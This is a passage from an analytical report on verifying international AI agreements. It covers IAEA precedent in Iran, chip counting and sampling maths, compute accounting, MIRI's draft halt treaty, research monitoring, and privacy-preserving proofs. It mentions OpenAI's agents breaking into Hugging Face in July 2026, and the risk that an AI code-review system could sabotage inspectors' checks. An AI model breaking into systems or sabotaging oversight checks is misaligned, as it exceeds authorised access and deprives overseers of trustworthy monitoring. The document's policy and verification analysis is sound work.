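But Iran had complained about leaks long before the war. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* describes one case, in which Reuters obtained a confidential report on Iran's plans to install advanced centrifuges in an underground plant at Natanz. Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that such reports reached the press before the agency declassified them. Every government on the Board would have had the same details even without the leak.

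This makes Iran's worry about future inspections harder to dismiss. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reported that Gharibabadi, by then deputy foreign minister, suggested on 15 November 2026 that the agency probably wanted access to measure how well American weapons had worked. Whatever the agency intends, its inspectors would have to establish which equipment had survived and where the uranium was. Even if Iran trusted every inspector, it could fear the result, because a government planning another attack would want this information and the United States sits on the Board that would receive the report.

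It is unclear how much an inspection would add to what the United States already knows. In June President Trump said he knew exactly where the uranium was. If so, confirming its location would do Iran little harm, though a report on the plants' condition might still help an attacker.

Iran's refusal is weak evidence of its intentions, because a government that wanted to hide uranium for a weapon would also keep inspectors out and give the same reasons. Damage from the 2025 strikes cannot fully explain the refusal. Inspectors had returned to many undamaged plants in autumn 2025, but in spring 2026 they had no access to ten facilities that the strikes had not touched. The threat of attack might explain it, since intact plants are also under threat. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the strikes reduced how much access Iran could safely allow at a time when other governments wanted more.

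RUSI's commentary warns that other countries may conclude from the strikes on Iran that openness does not protect them and may help an enemy choose targets. It adds that the IAEA already could not vouch for Iran's programme because Iran had refused to answer its questions, and that full openness might not have stopped the attack.

### The position in late 2026

In September 2026 the Board adopted another resolution on Iran. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the Board had taken the step needed to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China have opposed all the recent resolutions. Russia's ambassador blamed the United States for the loss of access, since inspectors had been working at Iran's sites until the bombing started.

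Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while President Trump was threatening its nuclear sites. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Al-Ahed News, an outlet linked to Hezbollah, reported in *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* that Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said Iran would consider each inspection request separately and review which inspectors it admits. Najafi claimed a legal right to suspend safeguards but said Iran had not used it. The agency says Iran cannot suspend them under any circumstances.

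At the Board's meeting that month, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Reuters, 2026). Grossi proposed "gradual, technical steps" to bring inspectors back and build confidence for a wider agreement (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026).

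On 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections of the attacked sites while refusing to condemn the strikes. Sada El-Balad's *إيران تشترط إدانة الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية للهجمات قبل تفتيش منشآتها النووية* also reports him as saying that Iran had put some of its nuclear plants underground because it expected the United States and Israel to attack them, even though all of them were under the agency's supervision.

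## The case for inspecting large data centres

Supporters of AI inspections want to borrow the IAEA's basic method. A state would declare its data centres, inspectors would count the chips there, and their agency would investigate any discrepancy. Training a leading model has usually taken tens of thousands of chips, in buildings whose power and cooling equipment is hard to hide. A fairly small inspectorate might therefore give governments a lot of assurance by visiting a limited number of sites.

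Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, makes this case in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. In September 2024, he expected international rules to concern only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. If spending kept growing, the largest training run of 2030 might use tens of millions of chips and 5,000 MW of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. He proposes an International AI Agency that would eventually hold trial inspections at the largest clusters. Inspectors might open only randomly chosen racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, to check whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment. These trials come last in his five-phase plan, after shared safety testing, common standards and remote monitoring.

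The argument depends on training staying large and concentrated. Belfield says his case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for compute, or if developers could spread a run across many sites. Algorithms have already improved enough for Anthropic to train frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP. With chips that can do 10^15 operations a second, used at 40% of capacity, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 33,000 chips, but a run of 10^25 takes only about 3,300. A rule meant to cover every model near the frontier would involve many more sites than a rule about the very largest runs, which might still involve few.

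### Physical access in place of unfinished technology

Governments could avoid sending inspectors if the hardware reported on itself. A chip might prove its location by answering a signal from a nearby server quickly enough, or keep a tamper-proof count of its operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, grades 20 mechanisms of this kind and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. By one estimate Ansari cites, chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips.

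Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready yet. They think chips that can securely report their location are at least two years away, whereas inspectors could start counting chips now. They also rate a registry of each chip's owner and location as highly feasible within a year.

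An inspector can see that a chip is there but not what it is computing. To find that out without special hardware, inspectors would need the operator's records and probably some of its code, which would reveal far more of the host's secrets than a walk through the building.

Physical access also makes the security problem easier to solve. Ansari argues that monitoring equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof, so long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals.

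### Six layers of verification

Inspections would be only one source of evidence. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six largely independent layers of verification. Each should be able to verify compliance on its own once fully developed, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so smaller projects would be exempt.

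| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Chips that both sides trust, which may mean replacing existing ones |
| Network taps | Devices compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Equipment installed beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Equipment in the data centre and probably a separate trusted cluster |
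| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | A safe way for staff to make contact |
| Interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Time with staff |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | No consent |

The taps and sensors in this scheme would depend on inspectors, though inspectors are not one of its layers. They would have to confirm that the devices cover every chip and that nobody has altered the devices since the last visit.

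Suppose each of the three layers that rely on people had a 30% chance of revealing a secret project. Together they would have a 66% chance if they were independent, but a government could weaken all three at once by confining the project to a small, loyal team. Counting chips or metering power would therefore add more than another way of questioning the same people.

Baker and colleagues also warn that careless verification could leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever controls it. Where monitoring equipment could also be used to enforce the rules, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

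### Declaring a site

The published proposals suggest that, before inspectors visited a site with 100,000 chips, the host would declare the site's address and owner, the number and model of the chips, and each chip's serial number. The agency would enter these details in its registry, and owners would update them whenever chips moved or changed hands.

Belfield thinks a registry could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. He was thinking mainly of the United States and its allies, so a registry that covered China would also need reports from Chinese chip makers and cloud companies.

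The parties would first have to agree on what counts as an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart borrow the definition in US export controls, which is based on total performance, performance relative to the chip's size, and whether its maker markets it for data centres. A host could exploit any gap in this definition, for instance by filling a hall with chips just below the limit. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay on lessons from nuclear verification, Panda (2026) calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)".

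A country's declaration of its large data centres proves little by itself, but it gives inspectors specific statements to check. It also shows them where the country's most important computing sites are, which would be useful to an attacker. Rivals already know many of the locations from satellite images, but they are less likely to know which chips are inside.

### Counting chips and reading serial numbers

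The inspectors would begin by walking through the halls and comparing the racks with the floor plan. This would show whether the building held roughly the declared amount of hardware. They would also see the cooling system, some of the security arrangements and how much room the site had to expand.

Racks can hold empty cases or older chips, so inspectors would open some of the racks and read the serial numbers. They should read the numbers from the hardware itself, because the operator controls any list the site's software produces. They could then compare the numbers with the registry and the manufacturer's sales records. Serial numbers would also make it harder for a host to move the same chips between two sites and have inspectors count them twice.

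Inspectors have to compare the registry with the hardware in both directions, because a site could pass either test and fail the other. To find missing chips, they pick entries from the registry and ask to see the hardware. To find undeclared chips, they pick hardware from the floor and look it up in the registry.

Serial numbers could reveal when the host bought its chips and from whom. This might be awkward for China, where some chips may have arrived in breach of US export controls. Even if China were keeping its promises about AI, it might refuse the check in order to protect its suppliers. Negotiators could perhaps agree to ignore past purchases, but the US government might find that hard to accept.

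### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Reading 100,000 serial numbers would take a long time, so inspectors would take a random sample. They could use the same formula as the IAEA:

n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of declared chips (100,000), d is the number of false entries, and β is the risk of missing all of them (0.05).

| False entries | Share of declared chips | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
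|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | About 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 10 | 0.01% | About 26,000 |

If 1% of the entries are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, because each check has a 99% chance of landing on a true one and 0.99^300 is about 0.05. When false entries are a small share of the total, the number of checks needed for the same chance is roughly 3 divided by that share. The size of the site hardly matters, so about 300 checks would also be enough to detect a 1% shortfall among a million chips with the same probability.

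The number of checks needed depends on what the missing chips could do. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 of these chips would take about eight years to perform 10^26 operations, and 100 would take about eighty. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification and enforcement should make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. A cheat limited to 1% of a site's chips would take about 100 times as long, so 300 checks seem reasonable for one site.

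A government could also take a few chips from each of many sites. Suppose it declared 2 million chips at 20 sites and secretly removed 1% from each. The resulting 20,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about five months. But inspectors who made 300 random checks at each site would almost certainly notice. The government could remove only about 230 chips in total if it wanted even a 50% chance of passing all 6,000 checks. Random sampling is therefore very effective at detecting diversion from declared sites, and a government intent on cheating would do better to use chips it had never declared.

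These figures assume that inspectors choose the sample on the spot and recognise every false entry they see. If they recognised only half, they would need twice as many checks. A random sample of 300 chips would be spread across about 270 racks if each rack held 72, and one team would need 45 hours at ten minutes a rack. Technicians might also have to take hardware offline to show the labels, which could interrupt a training run.

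Even a perfect count of the chips would not show what they were computing. It also couldn't show whether the site had trained a forbidden model before the inspectors came, whether somebody had copied that model elsewhere, or whether the host had another data centre.

### Tracing the network

To train one large model, chips must exchange huge amounts of data quickly, whereas small, separate groups of chips can answer users' questions. Inspectors could trace cables and examine switches to learn how many chips can work together. A site with 100,000 closely connected chips could train a frontier model, but it would be much less suitable if the same chips were in groups of 128 with only slow links between them.

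President Biden's 2023 reporting rule used a similar distinction. As Ansari notes, it covered large clusters only if their networks were faster than 100 gigabits a second. Such a test could go out of date as developers learn to train models over slower connections. A host could also rewire the site after the visit unless inspectors sealed or monitored the connections.

The layout of the network connecting the chips may be a trade secret. A rival's engineers could learn from it how the company keeps thousands of chips busy and where its bottlenecks are. Inspectors might avoid exposing some of this by recording only the size of each connected group of chips and the maximum speed between groups.

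### Accounting for the chips' time

The host would next have to explain how it had used the chips. War on the Rocks suggests that an agreement could require data centres to produce usage logs. Cloud companies already record which chips customers use and for how long, partly for billing and fraud detection, and Ansari thinks these records could be used for monitoring now. But a company that trains models in its own data centre may have no outside customers whose bills could confirm its account.

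Scher and Thiergart call the next step compute accounting. Inspectors multiply the number of chips by the hours available and subtract all the use they can verify. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. If training, customer service, repairs and idle time account for 206 million, 10 million remain. That is less than 5% of the total, but enough for a training run of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. The records would have to be accurate to within a few per cent to rule out such a run. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the same gap would matter much less.

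Power meters provide a partial check, because busy chips use more electricity than idle ones. They can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation or financial modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would lead to false alarms. A small training run could also go unnoticed in a large site's total. BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training, while a 100,000-chip site might draw 100,000 kilowatts or more.

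More detailed data would help identify AI training. Ansari cites software that did so with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and chip activity. But the test covered ten kinds of model in a cooperative setting, and nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work. The result therefore may not contradict Harack and colleagues' view that it is very difficult to classify what chips are doing.

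Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose an operator lists 1,000 jobs as something other than training, and ten of them are training. If the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it will flag nine or ten of the hidden training runs and about 50 jobs that are not training. Inspectors would have to investigate all of these, and they would learn from the logs how often the operator runs experiments and how much demand there is for its products.

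### Repeating part of a training run

An operator's accounts could balance even if it described a forbidden training run as a permitted one. Inspectors could test the description by repeating part of the work. The developer would save snapshots of the model during training. Inspectors would choose some at random, obtain the code and data used between each snapshot and the next, and run those stretches again on another cluster. If the results matched closely, the declared work probably took place. The results may not match exactly, because small differences in the order of calculations can change them slightly.

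The sampling formula also applies when inspectors check a training run by repeating parts of it. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 1,000 equal stretches and fakes 10% of them. Inspectors who repeated about 30 stretches, chosen at random, would have a 95% chance of including at least one fake. This would take nearly three months on 1,000 chips. If the run were divided into 10,000 stretches, they would still need to repeat about 30, but the work would take only nine days. However, the developer would have to store ten times as many snapshots of the model, each of which could fill 10 terabytes or more if the model had a trillion parameters.

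A partial re-run is the most informative step and the furthest from being ready. It requires a cluster that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues say researchers still need ways to detect code and data designed to fool the re-run. Inspectors could also gain access to the model weights, training data and code, unless cryptographic methods could hide them. The first inspections would probably have to omit this step and accept much weaker evidence about what the chips had done.

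### Following up anomalies

An honest site will have some errors in its records, because chips fail and technicians replace them before anyone updates the registry. If 0.5% of the entries were out of date, a sample of 300 would have a 78% chance of including at least one, so a single mismatch isn't proof of cheating. Eight or more would be much more suspicious, since at that error rate they would turn up by chance in only about one inspection in 6,000.

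Inspectors could begin by asking for a repair record or the broken chip. If the evidence didn't support the host's explanation, they could enlarge the sample, then interview engineers or ask to enter a closed part of the site. Each step would expose more, so hosts would probably want to agree on the order in advance. They would also want a way to resolve a false alarm without opening the whole building.

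A host might refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a breach in itself, or presume that the host is hiding a violation. Iran's case shows the limits of this approach, since the IAEA's Board can find a state in breach and still fail to get inspectors in.

Between visits, cameras and perimeter controls could show whether anyone had removed chips. Scher and Thiergart see precedents in nuclear treaties for such shared monitoring. Cameras would also record staff movements and changes to the equipment. But the cameras wouldn't reveal a forbidden run on chips that never left the building. An annual review of the records could come months after such a run had finished.

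### How chips compare with nuclear material

Chips are easier to count than plutonium. They are separate objects with serial numbers, while measurement errors at a large reprocessing plant can leave its annual plutonium balance uncertain by ten bombs' worth. The supply of AI chips is also more concentrated. According to Belfield, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, but many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Only about one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip, so an agency could ignore almost all other electronics.

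A missing chip would be harder to find than missing plutonium, because it gives off no radiation, leaves no telltale dust and looks much like other computer hardware. Finding one would also prove little, since the same AI chips can train a dangerous model or recommend films. Uranium enriched to 90%, by contrast, has few civilian uses, so finding it in an undeclared building is alarming.

Critics of the nuclear comparison also object that AI is software. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the store 8 kg short, but copying a model leaves nothing missing. Belfield replies that training a frontier model is still a physical process, which an agency could monitor much as the IAEA monitors uranium enrichment. This is a good reply for models not yet trained, but it doesn't help with those already published or stolen, which others can adapt with far less compute than the original training took.

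Rules about chips would also go out of date faster than nuclear rules. The IAEA can use the same estimate of how much plutonium a bomb needs for decades. Training compute for frontier systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, according to figures Ansari cites. An AI agency would need the power to revise its thresholds without reopening the whole treaty, and governments might hesitate to sign an agreement whose scope could change later.

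Chips age quickly, which helps inspectors in one respect. Plutonium remains usable for thousands of years, but Belfield points out that a hidden stock of chips soon falls behind new ones. This advantage would shrink under an agreement that held everybody else back, because an old cluster could then stay competitive for longer.

### Staffing an inspectorate

An agency might need fewer inspectors than its task suggests. Sending eight inspectors to each of 50 large sites for ten days, four times a year, would take 16,000 working days. If each inspector spent 100 days a year in the field, the agency would need 160 inspectors, fewer than the IAEA has. At $500,000 each per year, including travel and support, they would cost $80 million a year. By comparison, the chips at a single site with 100,000 of them would be worth about $3 billion at $30,000 each.

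Recruitment could be a bigger problem than the total cost. Experienced specialists in the UN system typically earn between $100,000 and $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay their best researchers at least several times as much. But careful technicians could do most of an agency's work, such as reading serial numbers, inspecting seals and tracing cables. The agency would need specialists in training large models mainly to assess usage records, repeated training runs and technical excuses that a technician couldn't judge.

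Hosts would also fear those specialists more than any other inspectors, because many would come from AI companies and might later return to one with knowledge of a competitor's methods. A long ban on working for competitors would reassure hosts but make the jobs harder to fill. Governments could lend their own experts, but hosts would then worry about spying. An agency could limit the problem by sending specialists only when technicians found something they couldn't explain, but a specialist's visit would then look like an accusation.

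### Why a state might accept inspectors

Belfield would reward countries for accepting the agency's rules. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. This incentive could be persuasive because companies have to keep buying new chips to stay competitive. The agency would also help members benefit from AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology. Belfield acknowledges that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the arrangement.

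The offer might also give China a way out of American chip controls. Even so, Belfield thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely, because of US-Chinese rivalry, China's objections to the controls and Western fears of Chinese spying. Such an agency could test its procedures on friendly governments, but it wouldn't tell the United States what China was training.

American and Chinese experts have so far asked for less when working together. In September 2026, members of a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University published proposals for managing military AI. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings wanted only humans to be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University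 proposed similar red lines and a military hotline for AI incidents. Despite the headline's comparison with nuclear safeguards, none of the measures described in the article would send inspectors into data centres. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals.

In November, Shih and colleagues, a Chinese and Western team, discussed three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and called for research that both countries can trust. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua's security centre, Dong also discusses independent checks that would not expose model weights or trade secrets, but warns that arms control inspections offer "only limited guidance" for AI. Panda proposes an exchange between verification experts and recommends preparing the technical work now, even if a political opportunity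 seems unlikely.

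## The case for deep monitoring to enforce a halt

Inspectors who count chips at large data centres could easily miss a project that uses a few dozen chips somewhere else. Most arms control treaties could still work after a miss that small, because a few hidden missiles seldom change the balance between superpowers. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, a single missed violation could lead to human extinction, and governments should give inspectors far more access than past treaties did.

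A halt might also have to last for decades. Suppose monitoring left a 1% chance each year that somebody would secretly build a superintelligence. Over 30 years, that would add up to a 26% chance. Keeping the total to 3% would mean cutting the yearly chance to 0.1%.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out such a halt in fifteen articles. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

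A government that believed its own superintelligence would kill its citizens would have little reason to cheat on a halt. Deep monitoring matters because some governments may doubt the danger or think they could control what they built. Those governments would also see the least reason to let inspectors in.

### What the draft agreement would require

The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body under the Council would track chips, review training runs and update the limits. In an emergency its director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

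| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Smaller training runs | Above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, and approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| The smallest training runs | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

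These limits are very low. California's reporting threshold is 100 times higher than the level at which the draft would ban training. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the draft would have banned its training.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips, run efficiently, could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore quickly break the reporting rule but not the ban.

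Governments would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Inspectors and sensors would then monitor the chips continuously, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. The Council could also cap the production of new chips. According to the model in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a secret project would catch up with the frozen frontier sooner if chip stocks kept growing during a pause, leaving other governments less time to respond.

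A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Members could impose sanctions on anyone trying to build superintelligence, including countries that had never signed. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb the data centres involved, and other members would agree in advance not to treat this as aggression.

### Why a limit on compute would not last

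Better algorithms would undermine the draft's limits just as they undermine reporting thresholds. If compute needs kept falling by two-thirds a year, as the draft assumes, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without reporting it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

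*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a paper from outside MIRI, gives an example of how much algorithms can reduce the compute needed for training. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on better chips and performed about the same or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but the reduction would be large even if the true number were three times higher.

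Limits on compute might slow the research behind such savings, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, estimated the hardware and total compute that researchers had used to develop each of 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of roughly 10^21 FLOP, about what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

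Both figures are well within what the draft would let anyone use without oversight. A small group could keep improving algorithms on legal hardware, and a hidden cluster of eight chips would be impossible to find in practice.

Barnett's count probably overstates how productive small-scale research is. It leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work of testing ideas in large models, and it counts minor and major improvements equally. Some of the most important innovations give different benefits at small and large scale, so researchers with eight chips might not know which ideas were worth pursuing. Researchers have also been using more compute to develop new ideas. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, and a cap would then prevent more innovations than it would today. But researchers working under a cap would look for ideas they could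 test with little compute. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

### Monitoring research and the people who do it

The draft would therefore also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, lets developers spread training across scattered sites, or improves AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal, and officials from the member countries would decide borderline cases.

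Verifying a halt means monitoring people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Including everyone who works for the main chip companies would raise the number to about a million.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use. Eight would help find secret projects, twelve would monitor organisations that have declared themselves, five would check what known chips are doing, and three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Some, such as interviews, could start soon, while others need much more research.

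Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find a secret project. Rewards for whistleblowers could follow the American programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Exposing a secret government laboratory might produce no penalties to share, so the money would have to come from elsewhere. The draft would also offer asylum to informants and their families.

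American and Chinese officials would interview researchers about their work since the ban. A researcher's own government might supervise the interview to prevent mistreatment, but few people would reveal a secret government project with that government's officials in the room. Scher also suggests lie detectors as extra screening, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable. Suppose 20 out of 20,000 researchers were working in secret, and a test were right 90% of the time for both the guilty and the innocent. It would flag 18 of the 20, along with about 2,000 innocent people.

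Investigators could also search offices, files and computers. Researchers usually record their ideas and experiments, so a search might find those records. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve the search warrants.

The draft agreement's version of this power is weaker. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the Executive Council agreed unanimously. The United States and China would both sit on the Council, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies or threaten to leave the agreement. Monitoring would therefore be least intrusive in the cases that matter most to the two main parties.

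Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to declare themselves to the inspectors. They could keep selling existing models but could no longer do frontier research. Auditors would work inside them full time, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Software might record what employees did on their work computers, and under the strictest rules employees would work in secure rooms without personal devices.

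An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only signs of banned research, so that human inspectors wouldn't see the company's other secrets. But the inspectors would need proof that the company had submitted all its code. They would also have to be sure that nobody could trick the AI system, and that the system wasn't sabotaging the checks.

Code review could be particularly useful at monitored data centres. A secret group might invent a better training method on a few chips, but it would need many more to get the full benefit. If inspectors read the code for every training run above 10^22 FLOP and allowed only methods on an approved list, the group couldn't use its method there without exposing itself. The group could still use a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

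Whistleblowers and interviews become less useful as AI takes over research from people, because anyone with a capable enough model and enough hidden chips could run a secret project with very few human witnesses. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to help much with building superintelligence. That judgement looks out of date now that METR has found AI speeding up research considerably at Anthropic. Enforcing a halt that began now would probably mean checking what people do with existing models as well as what they train, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive monitoring.

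### The costs to civil liberties and security

Scher warns that governments could misuse these mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. A government could accuse a troublesome scientist of working on a banned topic and keep the evidence secret. Even without such abuse, officials would have to keep revising the definition of banned research, and cautious scientists might avoid anything close to it.

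In the United States, the restrictions might face a constitutional challenge. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech. It might have done so in 1979, when the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

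Scher and colleagues reply that the current path carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism than their agreement would. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Scher and colleagues would limit abuses under the agreement through narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency. Their answer is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent a concentration of power they think is unlikely.

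The agreement would also expose a great deal of sensitive information. The technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it learned, including the results of inspections in other countries. Those countries would face the same checks but would not have the same right to see the results. Inspectors could not take data away from a training site, but they could remember what they had read there.

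Military and intelligence data centres could have fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automated checks. This would make the agreement easier to sign, but it would give a cheating government an obvious place to hide a project.

### Whether governments could ever agree

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a July 2026 reply to proposals for a ban, calls them unrealistic and ineffectual. It also warns that a ban could lead to deaths, because AI that might help someone design a deadly virus could also help scientists develop a vaccine quickly. The draft agreement would allow specialised medical AI, but Scher and colleagues concede that the world would lose some benefits of more capable general models and that America would give up its lead.

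Even supporters of international rules doubt that a halt is possible soon. Robert Trager, who helped develop the proposal for certifying national regulators, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026 that there was little hope for now of a binding US-Chinese treaty on the pace of AI development. Instead, he proposed an international body to set standards. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and wants a ban, acknowledged in *Persuasion* in June that Washington had little interest in international cooperation.

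A halt demands almost perfect detection, which makes Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security tradeoff worse. But if both governments believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, neither would expect to gain by building it, and both would lose enormously if the agreement collapsed. They might then tolerate much more exposure. Similarly, in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think a ban would be realistic if leaders came to believe in the danger, and that the main uncertainty is whether they will.

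MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft answers critics by saying that political will is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't". A frightening accident, public pressure or a better understanding of the risks might change leaders' minds. Abecassis, who worked on the draft, points out that former enemies have formed military coalitions against an urgent shared threat. But an invading army is much easier to recognise as a threat than a technology nobody has built, and many people expect to profit from AI.

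MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the full agreement at once. The United States and China might start by promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on essential infrastructure. They could then set up secure communication channels, notify each other of large training runs and test ways of checking limits before agreeing to any.

Opinion shifted somewhat in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, politicians in Britain and the United States proposed banning superintelligence, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. According to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September that would also require the government to seek an international ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation in the United States.

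A bill is not yet a law, and a domestic ban would be much easier to accept than Chinese auditors inside an American laboratory. The July break-in was the sort of near miss that MIRI thought might prompt rapid action, but five months later the United States and China still had no agreement to inspect each other's AI companies.

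## The case for proving compliance without revealing secrets

A government might accept very strict monitoring if its rival learned nothing except whether it was complying. Human inspectors can't guarantee this, because they remember what they see, but some computer scientists think machines could. If so, states could largely escape Coe and Vaynman's tradeoff.

Lawfare describes a method in which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other party only the result, with evidence that it used the right program and data. The United States and China could use this method to check each other's compliance with an AI treaty without giving up their secrets. Dong makes a similar case in China, arguing that the technical machinery should be built before trust, because trust is scarce. Diplomats often assume that rivals must build trust before they can cooperate.

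### Fixing the record in advance

Suppose two countries agree to limit training runs to 10^26 FLOP, and a developer in one of them claims that one of its runs used 8 × 10^25. The run had a million steps, each of which used 8 × 10^19 FLOP to process a batch of data and adjust the model slightly. The other country wants to check the total, while the developer wants to keep its data, code and weights secret.

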